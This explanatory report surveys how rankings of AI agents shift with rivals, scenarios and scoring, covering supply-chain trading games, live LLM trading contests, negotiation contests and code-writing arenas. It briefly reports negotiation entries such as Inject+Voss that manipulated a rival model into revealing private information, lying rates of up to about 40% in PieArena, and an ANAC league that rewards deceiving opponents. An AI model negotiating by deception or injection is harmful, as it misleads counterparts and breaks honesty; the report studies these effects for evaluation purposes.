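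The Deep Maize team kept this tactic secret until the second semi-final. In the group where Deep Maize used it, the agents made an average profit of $7.0 million. In the other group, they lost an average of $17.5 million. MinneTAC, which had averaged a profit of $13.9 million in the first semi-final, lost $25.0 million a game in the group without Deep Maize. Deep Maize finished second in the tournament, behind RedAgent, which bought components throughout the game and so depended less on first-day orders.

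The two groups contained different agents and faced different demand, so tournament results alone cannot isolate the effect of blocking. Estelle and colleagues therefore ran at least 30 games for each combination of early and ordinary buyers, with and without a blocking agent. Without a blocker, each additional early buyer reduced the six agents' combined profits by $20.9 million. Even so, the equilibrium had four early buyers and two ordinary ones. No early buyer could gain by stopping alone, which explains why sensible developers had followed one another into buying early despite the losses. With a blocker, the number of early buyers did not clearly affect total profits. All the agents were versions of Deep Maize, so the figures might differ for other designs.

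The organisers regarded the early discount as a design flaw and changed the rules for 2004. Kiekintveld, Vorobeychik and Wellman (2006), in *An analysis of the 2004 supply chain management Trading Agent Competition*, found that early buying still mattered. A new strategy that blocked other agents' access to suppliers at the start of the game was pivotal in the final. One new rule charged agents for storing components, but later analysis showed that no reasonable charge would have stopped early buying. The problem largely disappeared only in 2005, after deeper changes to how suppliers behaved. An agent's rank in those years partly reflected how well its developers had anticipated how other teams would respond to that year's rules.

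### Empirical game-theoretic analysis

A tournament tries only a few of the possible combinations of agents. Michael Wellman's group at the University of Michigan, which built Deep Maize, developed a way to study the rest. *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) describes the idea as using simulations to build a model of a game too complicated to write down as equations. *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of the TAC Supply Chain Game* (Jordan, Kiekintveld and Wellman, 2007) applied it to agents that teams had released after the 2005 and 2006 tournaments.

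Six different agents can fill the six places in a game in 462 ways, since an agent can appear more than once. To save computing time, Jordan and colleagues filled the places in pairs, with the same agent in both places of a pair. That left three choices per game and only 56 combinations.

The 2005 agents played 2,110 valid games, with at least 28 for each combination. Each game took an hour on seven processors. A game was discarded if any agent failed to send messages on six or more days.

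Profits are higher when customers want more computers. To remove some of this luck from the scores, the researchers used tournament results to estimate how much demand affected profits, then adjusted each score for that game's demand.

The average scores show how much an agent earns in each combination, and therefore whether a participant would gain by switching to another agent. The researchers searched for a stable mix of agents, or equilibrium, by simulating a population in which agents with above-average profits gain a larger share. For 2005, the simulation produced a mix of 40% PhantAgent, 38% Mertacor and 11% TacTex, with two other agents sharing the rest.

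The ranking scores each agent by how much one participant would gain or lose by switching to it while everyone else's agents come from that equilibrium mix. Like Nash averaging, this method uses an equilibrium to determine which rivals count, but its payoffs come from complete six-agent games rather than a table of pairwise wins.

The 2005 equilibrium already differed from the tournament results. TacTex won the final with an average profit of $4.74 million, while PhantAgent was eliminated in the semi-finals with an average loss of $6.64 million. Jordan and colleagues then ranked eleven agents from both years against an equilibrium of 2006 agents. Nine of the eleven are shown here.

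| Agent | Loss from switching to it ($ million) | Average profit in that year's final ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| TacTex 2006 | 0 | 5.85 |
| PhantAgent 2006 | 0 | 4.15 |
| Deep Maize 2006, semi-final version | 0 | did not play |
| Mertacor 2005 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Deep Maize 2006, final version | 0.95 | 3.58 |
| PhantAgent 2005 | 1.51 | did not play |
| Deep Maize 2005 | 3.18 | −0.22 |
| MinneTAC 2006 | 3.48 | −2.70 |
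| TacTex 2005 | 5.96 | 4.74 |

The 2005 champion comes last, below an agent that failed to reach that year's final. The Deep Maize team also appears to have made a mistake in 2006 by replacing its semi-final version with a weaker one. The top three tie because every agent in the mix earns the same at an equilibrium, so this ranking cannot separate them.

The new ranking is not necessarily the true one. TacTex could learn from one tournament game to the next, but the released version kept no memory between games, so the analysis may have removed one of its strengths. Nearly all the agents did badly against copies of themselves, and because the analysis assigned agents in pairs, every agent always faced at least one copy. The 2005 agents also had to play under the 2006 rules. Wellman and colleagues add that such a model normally includes only some of the possible strategies, so a new agent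 could change the equilibrium and therefore the ranking. But the tournament and the analysis largely agreed on the best 2006 agents, which is better evidence of their strength than either result alone.

### Language models in live markets

Since 2025, most attention has moved to contests in which language models trade at current market prices. Live trading has a clear advantage over a test on old prices because a model cannot have seen the prices in training. *AI-Trader* (2025) gives this as a reason for its live benchmark, in which six models trade US stocks, Chinese stocks and cryptocurrencies.

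The best-known of these contests is Alpha Arena, run by the company Nof1. Its first season ran from 18 October to 3 November 2025. Six models each received $10,000 of real money to trade cryptocurrencies, with identical prompts and market data. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives the final balances as $12,231 for Qwen3 Max, $10,489 for DeepSeek, $5,799 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, $5,445 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, $4,208 for Grok 4 and $4,126 for GPT-5. The figures vary between reports, and Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can't trade crypto* puts GPT-5's loss at 63%.

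The models in Alpha Arena hardly competed with one another. A $10,000 account is too small to move a large market much, so adding or removing an entrant would barely change the other results. In simulated businesses such as Vending-Bench Arena, by contrast, one agent can take customers from another through its prices. The Alpha Arena models mainly competed against everyone else in the cryptocurrency market, and nobody can replay those 17 days with different traders or news. The contest therefore avoids the problem in the supply-chain game, but its ranking depends on a single period.

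The order changed even within that period. In October, *Which AI trades crypto best* (The Bit Times, 2025) reported Grok 4 in the top two with a return of more than 14%, but it finished fifth with a loss of 58%. Protos reported that Grok, GPT-5 and Gemini bet on falling prices more often than the other models, and that Claude rarely did. A few weeks of rising or falling prices would favour one of these habits over the other, without showing which model was better at predicting prices.

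Seventeen days of trading reveal little about a trader's skill, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a trader has a Sharpe ratio of 1, meaning that its expected gain over a year, beyond what cash would earn, equals the typical random swing in its annual returns. Over T years, the expected gain grows in proportion to T but the random swing grows only with √T, so the ratio of gain to swing is √T. After 17 days, T is about 0.047 and the ratio is 0.22, so the typical random swing is more than four times the expected gain. The ratio takes four years to reach 2, a common threshold for ruling out chance. A trader with a Sharpe ratio of 2 would need one year.

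Two of the six models made a profit, which is also weak evidence of skill. If each model had an independent 50% chance of making a profit, at least two would do so 89% of the time. The actual chances were neither exactly even nor independent, because the models paid trading fees and often traded the same coins. But one model had to come first, and a single run per model can't show whether the same one would come first again.

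Nof1's next season, which ended in December 2025, moved to US stocks and added more runs. ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament* (2025) reports that Grok 4.20 gained an average of 12% over two weeks and made money in all four competitions. Four profits are stronger evidence than one, but the competitions took place in the same market at the same time, so an agent that mainly bought shares would have gained in all four if the market rose. GPT-5.1 came second, although GPT-5 had finished last in the first season. The model version, the market and the dates all differed, so the improvement could have come from any of them.

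Longer contests help more than extra runs on the same days. Repeated runs can average out the randomness in a model's decisions, but not the luck of being tested during a particular fortnight. *When Agents Trade* (2025) introduced a live contest that had been running for two months at publication and would continue indefinitely. The paper criticises narrower tests because they reveal little about how agents cope when a rising market starts to fall. Even two months gives a ratio of only about 0.4 for the trader in the calculation above. HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (July 2026) announced results from Agentic Trader, a test of language models as independent currency traders. Currency prices behave differently from cryptocurrency prices, but the length of the test limits what it can show in the same way.

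A short contest can still show how much risk an agent takes. Four of Alpha Arena's six models lost more than 40% of their money in 17 days. Bad luck may have determined which models lost, but losses that large require large bets, and a user might reasonably reject an agent for making them. According to AI World, the first season's stated goal was to maximise risk-adjusted returns, although the published standings list account balances. *AI-Trader* also found that most of its agents had poor returns and weak risk management.

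*AI-Trader* also concludes that general intelligence does not automatically make a model good at trading, and *LiveTradeBench* (2025) reports a similar disconnect between ordinary benchmark scores and live results. Short trading contests are weak evidence for this conclusion, though it may be true. If luck decides most of the order, trading ranks will correlate weakly with any other measure, even if more capable models are better traders.

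## How the scenario and the measure decide the winner in negotiation contests

The ranking of trading programs changed when researchers replaced their rivals. Premise 2 also requires the ranking to hold in other scenarios. Negotiation contests are a good test of this, because organisers can keep the same agents and change the subject of the negotiation or the measure of success. Success could mean winning good terms, finding a deal that suits both sides, leaving a good impression or reaching a deal at all, and an agent that does well on one measure may do badly on another.

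### One negotiation, several scores

Suppose a shopping agent negotiates with a bicycle seller over the price, the delivery date and the payment date. The customer needs the bicycle soon and has the money ready. The seller needs cash and finds early delivery only slightly inconvenient. The points below show how much each option is worth to each side. Neither side can see the other's points.

| Issue | Option | Buyer's points | Seller's points |
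|---|---|---|---|
| Price | High | 0 | 40 |
| Price | Middle | 20 | 20 |
| Price | Low | 40 | 0 |
| Delivery | This week | 60 | 0 |
| Delivery | Next month | 0 | 20 |
| Payment | Now | 0 | 60 |
| Payment | In three months | 20 | 0 |

If they fail to agree, each side gets 30 points by dealing with someone else.

On price, whatever one side gains the other loses. Delivery and payment timing allow a trade. At the middle price, late delivery and late payment give each side 40 points, while early delivery and early payment give each side 80. Value created is the two sides' combined points, which is 80 in the first deal and 160 in the second. Value claimed is the points one side gets.

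Suppose two buying agents both find the good trade on delivery and payment. The tough agent insists on the low price. A deal gives it 100 points and the seller 60, but half of the sellers walk away. The agreeable agent accepts the middle price, gets 80 points from a deal and reaches one 90% of the time.

| Measure | Tough agent | Agreeable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's average when there is a deal | 100 | 80 |
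| Buyer's average over all negotiations | 65 | 75 |
| Average value created over all negotiations | 110 | 150 |
| Buyer's average over all negotiations, if no deal gave the buyer 60 points | 80 | 78 |

The tough agent leads if the organisers count only completed deals, and the agreeable one leads if they count every negotiation. The last row also counts every negotiation, but the buyer now has a good alternative. The buyer therefore loses less when a seller walks away, so the tough agent leads again. Neither agent's behaviour changes between rows.

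### Warm and tough agents

A contest at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) produced the same kind of reversal in February 2025. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (*Advancing AI Negotiations*, 2025) modelled it on Axelrod's tournaments, but their entrants wrote prompts (instructions for a language model) instead of programs. The contest had 278 participants, with 254 in a preliminary round and 197 in the final. The ranking compares prompts rather than models, because every agent ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, and the organisers told the model to pretend it had never learned anything about negotiation except the entrant's advice.

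Entrants first practised by haggling over a used lamp. The organisers then tested the agents on an undisclosed scenario, the sale of a used table, and told entrants how they had done. Before the final, entrants had five days to revise their prompts, using the lamp and a new rental contract for practice. In the final, each agent negotiated with every other agent in both roles in three scenarios: the sale of a chair, a rental contract and an employment contract. The two rounds produced 180,098 negotiations.

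The organisers scored agents on value claimed, value created, the impression they left on their counterparts, and how few messages they needed. The counterparts were also language models, so the impression scores came from questionnaires those models filled in. In a separate check on 228 cases, a model read transcripts of people's negotiations, and its ratings had a correlation of 0.58 with the people's own. This moderate correlation is good enough for comparing groups of agents but not for predicting how one customer would feel.

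Another model, GPT-4.5, rated every prompt from 0 to 100 on warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy, and on dominance, meaning firmness in pushing one's own interests. In the rental scenario, a prompt rated 50 points warmer earned about 226 more points per negotiation on average, but about 90 fewer when counting only negotiations that ended in a deal. Warm agents got slightly worse terms but reached more deals, and failing to reach a deal left each side with only 500 points, while the average deal was worth about 2,700.

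A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that warmth would have stopped being an advantage if a failed negotiation had been worth about 2,200 points instead of 500. This assumes that the agents would have behaved the same way. The finding would thus survive a moderate change in the scenario, but it gives little guidance to a negotiator who already holds another offer almost as good. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, told Walsh in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may matter less when the other side has very poor alternatives, because that side may keep negotiating however coldly the agent behaves.

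Warmer agents made more deals and claimed more value in all four scenarios, including the employment contract, which entrants had not practised. Among completed deals, dominant agents claimed more value in the chair and employment scenarios, but not clearly more in the other two. Results varied widely around these averages, and warmth explained only about 1% of the differences between individual rental negotiations. The organisers also did not assign warmth at random, so people who wrote warm prompts may have written better prompts in other ways.

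MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), the press release for the published paper, says that warm agents consistently outperformed cold and ruthless ones. This fairly summarizes the averages over all negotiations but leaves out the reversal among completed deals. The release's example of an agent called Therapist 2.0 is more helpful. The agent was told to build rapport above all else, then use what it learned to get as much value as possible from the deal. It reached deals, claimed value and left a good impression.

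After feedback from the preliminary round, prompts became less warm and more dominant on average among the 157 entrants whose prompts the researchers could compare across both rounds. Yet warm prompts had claimed more value in the preliminary round. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that competitive pressure may explain the change. If so, comparing themselves with rivals led these entrants to adapt their prompts in a way that probably hurt their results.

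The contest also had different leaders on different measures. Some entries did well by manipulating the rival model into revealing private information. One of them, Inject+Voss, was among the best at claiming value, but it ranked in the bottom 12% on counterparts' ratings of the impression it left, which lowered its overall rank. Someone who looked only at value claimed might have chosen it, even though the tactic relied on a weakness of the rival model and would probably fail against a person.

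The measures sometimes favor the same agent. NegoMate, the overall winner, earned the most points in the multi-issue scenarios, ranked in the 99th percentile for value created and left the second-best impression of all the agents. Before negotiating, it worked through its goals, the importance of each issue and its walk-away point. Its win probably wasn't luck, and is much better evidence than a single 17-day trading run, because the leading ranks settled after about 200 negotiations per agent and each agent played 392 per scenario in the final.

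A tough opening need not reduce the chance of a deal either. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026), five leading models negotiated prices with one another 15,000 times. The most successful model opened with extreme offers and then made measured concessions. It had the largest share of the available gains and the highest deal rate. A cautious model that conceded quickly had the lowest deal rate as a buyer and got the smallest share of the gains.

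A seller that starts high and comes down in steps can get a high price from a keen buyer and still reach a deal with a reluctant one. The tough agent in the bicycle example lost deals because it refused to move on price. A tough opening offer is different from a cold tone, so Bergemann and colleagues' result does not contradict the MIT finding. An agent could open with an extreme price, phrase it warmly and concede in time to reach a deal.

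How much an agent loses from a rejected proposal depends on what happens next. *Strategic tradeoffs between humans and AI in multi-agent bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that in multiplayer bargaining games, Bayesian agents, which use probability theory to choose their offers, gained the most with aggressive proposals that others often rejected. An organiser who ranked those agents by how often others accepted their proposals would have missed their main strength.

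Developers face the same choice of measure when they train an agent. Bergemann and colleagues first trained two small models to imitate example negotiations. This roughly doubled the models' share of the gains but lowered their deal rate. Further training by trial and error against a fixed opponent restored the deal rate but reversed some of the increase in share. They attribute this trade-off to the reward, which did not distinguish between walking away sensibly and accepting a bad deal.

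### When the scenario changes

Many scenarios favour one role. A job candidate with another offer has an easier task than one without, and the side that speaks first may have an advantage. If each model plays only one role, the result depends on both skill and position. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) adapted scenarios from business-school courses and had 13 language models play each role against every other model six times per scenario, then jointly estimated the models' skills and the advantages of position.

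Their scoring starts from the gains of a deal, which they call the pie: the two sides' combined payoff minus what both would have had without a deal. In the bicycle example, the good trade creates 160 points and the two alternatives are worth 60, so the pie is 100. The tough buyer gets 100 points, 70 more than its alternative, and therefore has 70% of the pie. The model for the expected share is

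expected share of A = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

x = skill of A − skill of B + first-speaker effect + role effect

This resembles the Bradley-Terry model, but it predicts a share of the gains rather than the chance of a win. Suppose nobody benefits from speaking first and the role effect for a recruiter is 0.4. Two equally skilled models would then split the pie 60 to 40 in the recruiter's favour. If the recruiter gets only 55%, the formula rates it as less skilled than its rival, even though it got more than half of the pie.

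The correction removes the advantage a role gives every model, but not the difference between a model's skill at haggling and its skill at trading concessions. In the price-only scenario, GPT-5 was clearly first among the models without extra software. When Zhu and colleagues combined the two multi-issue scenarios, several leading models were too close to separate. The overall ranking pools all three scenarios, so its order depends partly on that mix. A buyer who wants an agent only to haggle over prices should look at the price-only results.

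The harness also changed the models' ranking. Zhu and colleagues gave each model software that tracked the other side's apparent preferences and planned each round. In the multi-issue scenarios, this moved ERNIE 4.5 from 12th to 7th and Grok 3 Mini from 11th to 8th, while the leading models gained less.

They also tested cooperation by having two copies of the same model negotiate a job offer. Twenty-three pairs of business students had averaged 87% of the largest possible combined value. Copies of GPT-5 reached 96%, but copies of Claude Opus 4.5 reached only 80%, significantly less than the students. Yet Zhu and colleagues count Claude Opus 4.5 among the leading models in the multi-issue contest against other models. With the extra software, its copies reached 90%. A company that wants both sides to do well, for example because its own agents will negotiate with one another, could therefore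 prefer a different model from a company that wants the larger share.

PieArena also measured honesty, which payoffs don't measure. A judge assessed how often models lied, and the rates ranged from below 10% for some xAI models to about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro.

Agents can also do well because a whole family of scenarios has the same simple structure. The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) has run every year since 2010, and for most of that time its entrants were conventional programs. Its classic scenarios resemble the bicycle table, with a fixed list of issues and private points for each side that add up across the issues. Entrants developed strategies for making offers, deciding when to accept and estimating what the opponent wanted. But the researcher de Jonge found that MiCRO, a strategy that neither learns nor models its opponent, outperformed the strongest agents from four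 editions. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (De Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) describes this result and says that MiCRO exploited regularities in the scenarios. The winners' ranks therefore did not show that their more elaborate methods were necessary, though those methods may be useful elsewhere.

ANAC now runs leagues with different tasks and measures. In the supply-chain league, an agent negotiates for the manager of a simulated factory. ANAC's *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition at IJCAI 2026* offered awards in two tracks of this league, Standard and OneShot. The 2026 main league rewarded agents for the agreement they reached and for how well they deceived their opponent, according to ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League (ANL)*. In the league where agents bargain with people, ANAC's *HAN* lists separate winners for individual advantage and for subjective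 evaluation. An agent that deceives well could therefore gain in the main league but lose favor with human judges. The 2027 edition will add a league in which an agent and a person negotiate as a team.

The surrounding market is part of the scenario too. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues built a simulated freight market with nine kinds of negotiating program, each playing both a shipper, who needs goods moved, and a carrier, who moves them. Some programs followed fixed rules, some searched through possible offers or calculated the best one, and others had learned from examples or by trial and error. Every shipper bargained with every carrier at the same time, with six turns per side. A matching procedure then assigned each shipper at most one carrier, based on shippers' preference for the lowest agreed price and carriers' preference for the highest. A carrier could therefore negotiate a high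 price and still get no work because the shipper had agreed a lower price with another carrier.

The market ran with nine programs on each side, and then with only seven on one side, leaving out each of the 36 possible pairs in turn. No program led in every condition and role. The clearest reversal involved a program that had learned by trial and error in isolated one-to-one negotiations. It beat all eight rival carriers when carriers were scarce. When shippers were scarce, the share of negotiations in which it found a match fell from 62% to 16%, a problem that a test with one shipper and one carrier would not have revealed. Seven shippers can employ at most 78% of nine carriers, so the shortage alone does not explain such a low rate.

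Nine language models took part in an extension of the tournament. Against the two strongest conventional programs, they lost 32 of 36 comparisons by a statistically significant margin and won none. This is weak evidence about leading models, because the nine were much smaller, at 1 to 72 billion parameters. Speed also affected the results. One version of DeepSeek-R1 found a match only 2.5% of the time because its answers took longer than the 90 seconds allowed when run on the researchers' single-GPU workstation. Faster hardware might have changed its rank without any change in how it negotiated.

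### Free and scripted rivals

In most of these contests, agents negotiate with other agents that choose freely what to say and offer. This is realistic if an agent will meet similar ones in use, and it lets rivals find weaknesses the organisers did not foresee, as the manipulative entries did at MIT. But a poor result is hard to interpret. A buyer may have missed a deal because it misread the seller, because it read the seller correctly but made a bad offer, or because the seller behaved erratically.

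*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses TERMS-Bench, in which the tested model negotiates a price with a scripted counterpart. For each negotiation, the simulator draws the counterpart's price limit, urgency and stance, which can be conciliatory, neutral or aggressive. The tested model cannot see these traits, but the researchers can. Thirteen models each faced the same 1,800 negotiations, so differences in their results did not come from easier opponents.

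The benchmark separates two parts of a negotiator's result:

average share of the gains = deal rate × average share when there is a deal

If two agents each close 95% of possible deals, but one gets 60% of the gains from each deal and the other gets 40%, their average shares of the possible gains are 57% and 38%. Zhang and colleagues found that leading models closed nearly all the possible deals but differed in how much they gained from them, so a ranking by deal rate would hardly separate them. The benchmark also includes negotiations in which no price suits both sides. A high deal rate is a fault in these cases, because at least one side must have accepted a loss in each deal.

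Because the researchers know the script, they can find out where a model goes wrong. They repeat a negotiation and give the model the correct probabilities for the counterpart's hidden traits. If it now does better, it had been drawing poor conclusions from the offers and messages. They then tell the model the actual traits, and any further improvement shows how much the remaining uncertainty had hurt its performance. Any remaining gap between the model and the best strategy they can calculate comes from acting badly on correct information. A developer could use these results to decide what to fix, which would be hard to do from a lower rank in a free contest.

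A developer can learn a script and exploit it. If a counterpart always lowers its price after two refusals, an agent can refuse twice and score well without becoming a better negotiator. TERMS-Bench makes this harder by using six families of counterpart, which differ in how strongly they react to the agent's latest moves and in whether their messages reveal their stance. One family adds random noise and another applies pressure. But the families are still fixed, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their best strategy is best only for their simulator. A scripted counterpart also sets prices by formula, so it would not reproduce every weakness of a language model that follows instructions.

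Free contests between language models also have problems. In a benchmark by Abdelnabi and colleagues, language models play multi-issue negotiation games of adjustable difficulty, and the original study found a large gap between generations of models. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues cite a 2026 reproduction, which found that ranking models on this benchmark was less objective than it had first appeared. They take this as a warning against treating any one negotiation leaderboard as settled.

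Tests against people avoid some of these problems, but they are slow and expensive. Zhu and colleagues collected 167 negotiation sessions involving people, compared with more than 25,000 between models. GPT-5 did as well as or better than the business students it negotiated with. For a company whose agents will negotiate with people, this result is more relevant than another win over a language model, although a class of trained students is also only one kind of opponent.

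The freight tournament suggests a useful middle course. Its nine programs competed freely, but the researchers had built them and kept them unchanged, so they could investigate surprising results. A second program that had learned by trial and error, this time against rivals, found a match more than 91% of the time in every condition, but as a shipper it earned less than the other eight programs in two of the three conditions. The researchers traced this to an error in their own setup, which gave some of the program's inputs different values in the tournament than in training. Without access to the program, they could easily have mistaken the fault for a weakness of the learning method.

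## Contests in which agents learn between rounds

In some newer contests, the agents study their results and revise their own work, whereas people revised the agents in the trading and negotiation contests. The organisers of these newer contests want to know which agent learns best. Premise 2 then requires that what an agent learned from one set of rivals also helps it against others.

An agent's score can rise between rounds because it has improved at the task, because it has learned to beat one rival, or because it was lucky. Suppose the haggler in the bicycle market loses to the comparer and rewrites its own instructions. It may learn to ask every seller for a price before it bargains, which would help it in almost any market. It may instead learn that the comparer always contacts sellers in alphabetical order and start from the other end of the list, which helps only against the comparer.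 Or it may reword its messages, bargain exactly as before and do better next time by luck. The next round's score could be the same in all three cases.

### Rewriting programs in CodeClash

In CodeClash, Yang and colleagues had eight language models write programs for six arenas, where the programs steer snakes in a survival contest, crash rival programs in a shared computer memory (the game Core War), play poker, gather resources, fight with tanks or command teams of robots. Two models compete in each tournament, which lasts 15 rounds. In each round, each model has up to 30 steps to read files and earlier match logs, run tests and edit its program. The two programs then play each other, usually 1,000 times. The model that wins more rounds wins the tournament. Each of the 28 pairs of models played ten tournaments in each arena, for a total of 1,680 tournaments and 25,200 rounds.

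| Model | Elo, all arenas | Elo, Core War | Elo, poker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1389 | 1641 | 1248 |
| GPT-5 | 1360 | 1199 | 1599 |
| o3 | 1343 | 1348 | 1277 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1223 | 1339 | 1233 |
| GPT-5 mini | 1200 | 926 | 1429 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1125 | 1043 | 978 |
| Grok Code Fast | 1004 | 1170 | 886 |
| Qwen3 Coder | 952 | 929 | 945 |

The margins of error are 16 to 20 points for the overall ratings and 43 to 73 points for the two single arenas. Claude Sonnet 4.5 leads overall but comes fourth in poker. Its poker rating is too close to those of o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 to say which of the three is better, but GPT-5 is clearly ahead of them all. By the Elo formula, GPT-5 should beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 88% of poker tournaments and lose to it in 93% of Core War tournaments. Their overall ratings imply a nearly even match, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 winning 54% of the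 time.

The overall order also depends on which arenas the organisers chose. Without Core War, a simple average of the remaining five ratings would put GPT-5 first, with 1432 to Claude Sonnet 4.5's 1382. The number of players mattered less. When six of the models played Core War together, only GPT-5 and Grok Code Fast, which had similar ratings, swapped places.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 won 71% of its rounds overall, but less than a third of the rounds that followed a loss. After five losses in a row, it won fewer than 15%, and every other model won fewer than 10%. Yang and colleagues conclude that models struggle to reconsider a strategy that has failed. But most of a model's losses come against strong rivals or in arenas that do not suit it, and it plays the next round against the same rival in the same arena. Suppose a model never changes its program, and wins 95% of rounds in seven out of ten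 tournaments and 10% in the other three. It wins about 70% of its rounds overall, but only 20% of those straight after a loss. A low comeback rate therefore shows that the losing model did not catch up, either because it did not improve or because it improved only as fast as its rival.

Records of how the models worked are better evidence of poor learning. Yang and colleagues used GPT-5 to assess the commands each model had run. On a sample of 100 records, GPT-5 agreed with the majority of three human reviewers 88% to 94% of the time, depending on the question. Apart from the two Claude models, every model made edits unsupported by its logs, tests or analyses in more than 65% of rounds. o3 did so in almost 80% of rounds and tested its changes in only about one in five, yet it came third overall. Its rank is probably due more to how well it writes programs than to what it learned from playing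 them.

In the snake arena, Yang and colleagues compared the ten programs that each model had written in the same round against the same rival. On a scale where 1 means identical, GPT-5's average similarity score fell from 0.41 in round 1 to 0.16 in round 15. They describe this growing variety as creativity. It could also be drift, since a model that had found the same effective answer to a rival each time would probably have written more similar programs.

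Another experiment made it much easier to adapt to a particular rival by giving Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a copy of their opponent's code from the previous round before each edit. GPT-5's share of rounds won rose by 7.8 points to 74.6%, although it opened the code in only 12.8% of rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 opened it in 99.3% of rounds, and its share fell by 1.8 points. The paper calls the arena Core War in one place and Halite, the resource-gathering game, in another. The standings fit Halite, where GPT-5 had the higher rating. Each pair played only ten tournaments, so the small changes may be due to chance, but reading the rival's code clearly did not give Claude Sonnet 4.5 a large advantage.

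All eight models date from 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since, so the comeback rates and testing habits may not apply to current models.

### Measuring learning in CATArena

Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) tried to measure learning directly in *CATArena*. Their agents write programs that play Gomoku (a game of getting five stones in a row), Texas Hold'em poker, bridge and chess. After each round, every agent receives the match logs and all the agents' code. The researchers repeated each four-round tournament four times. At the end, programs from all rounds play one another, so an agent's last program can meet a rival's first.

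Scores run from 0 to 1. Global learning compares an agent's later programs with its first:

G(n) = average score of the agent's round-n program against every other program, from all agents and all rounds

global learning = average of G(n) − G(1) over all rounds after the first

Counter-adaptation instead measures whether the agent found an answer to what its rivals had just done:

A(n) = average score of the agent's round-n program against its rivals' programs from round n − 1

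B(n − 1) = average score of the agent's round-(n − 1) program against those same rival programs

counter-adaptation = average of A(n) − B(n − 1) over all rounds after the first

A further measure, self-improvement, is the correlation between the round number and a program's average score against the agent's own other versions.

Fu and colleagues ran a first group of six models in the same simple harness. A second group contained four commercial coding tools and the best agent from the first group. The table counts the agents with positive global learning under the standard rules.

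| Game | First group, out of 6 | Second group, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Texas Hold'em | 5 | 5 |
| Bridge | 2 | 4 |
| Gomoku | 2 | 3 |
| Chess | 0 | 2 |

In the first group, most results outside poker were zero or negative. In Gomoku, Claude 4 Sonnet and Qwen3-Coder had the highest first-round scores, 0.88 and 0.85, and then the largest declines, with global learning of −0.45 and −0.52. Luck in the first round may explain part of these declines, but drops of about half the scale suggest the agents also damaged programs that had worked well.

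Fu and colleagues conclude that the agents improved collectively in simpler games but not in harder ones. The correlation between round number and the agents' average performance was 0.75 in poker and −0.74 in chess. With only four rounds, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.95 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The pattern is plausible, but these correlations are weak evidence for it.

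They also changed the rules of each game, for example by removing cards or swapping the ranks of poker hands. Under the standard poker rules, Claude 4 Sonnet led the first group after one round with a score of 0.58, and GPT-5 scored 0.16. Under the changed rules, Claude 4 Sonnet fell to 0.13 and GPT-5 rose to 0.87. Premise 2 fails here because a different version of the same game changed the winner.

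The generalisability measure subtracts the standard score from the score under changed rules, which penalises agents with high standard scores. Claude 4 Sonnet had the worst average rank in the first group on this measure, yet its first-round programs had the best average rank under the changed rules. The score under the changed rules is therefore a better guide than the difference for choosing an agent to handle unfamiliar rules.

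The researchers also asked the models to choose moves directly in chess endgames. The models' choices differed greatly from those of the programs they had written. A contest between programs can therefore rank the models as programmers without showing which model would play best if it chose the moves itself.

### When each agent answers the last move

Positive counter-adaptation can look like progress and continue forever without the agents getting any better. Suppose two agents play rock-paper-scissors, scoring 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. Both start with rock. In every later round, each plays the move that would have beaten its rival's last move.

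| Round | Both agents play | Score in this round | Score against rival's previous move | Average against all other programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | 0.5 | – | 0.50 |
| 2 | Paper | 0.5 | 1 | 0.64 |
| 3 | Scissors | 0.5 | 1 | 0.36 |
| 4 | Rock | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |

Each new move scores 1 against the rival's previous move, and the agent's previous move had only drawn with it, so counter-adaptation is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 in every round. Each new move is a real improvement against the rival's last move, but the moves form a cycle, and by round 4 both agents are back where they started.

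Global learning detects the problem because it includes old programs. The last column treats each agent's move in each round as a separate program, making eight in all. The paper program from round 2 plays four rocks, two scissors and one other paper, so it scores (4 + 0 + 0.5)/7, or 0.64. Scores in the later rounds differ from the round 1 score by 0.14, −0.14 and 0, so global learning is 0.

If the contest had ended after round 2, however, global learning would have been 0.67. The programs would have been two rocks and two papers, and paper would have looked like a better strategy because nobody had yet played scissors. So even this measure depends on which programs the agents happened to write.

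### Past versions and fixed opponents

Replaying past versions shows whether an agent has forgotten how to beat an old strategy, but not how strong the whole group is. Two agents may keep drawing whether they improve at the same rate or both get worse. Testing them against an outside opponent that never changes can distinguish these cases, provided the rules also stay fixed. The supply-chain game's rules changed between tournaments, so a change in profit could have come from the rules instead of the agents.

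*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used both past versions and outside opponents in Core War. A language model writes a program and repeatedly proposes changes to it, and a simulator scores each result. The search sorts programs by how many processes they start and how much memory they cover, and keeps the best of each type. This preserves unusual programs that may be weak at first but could lead to strong ones later.

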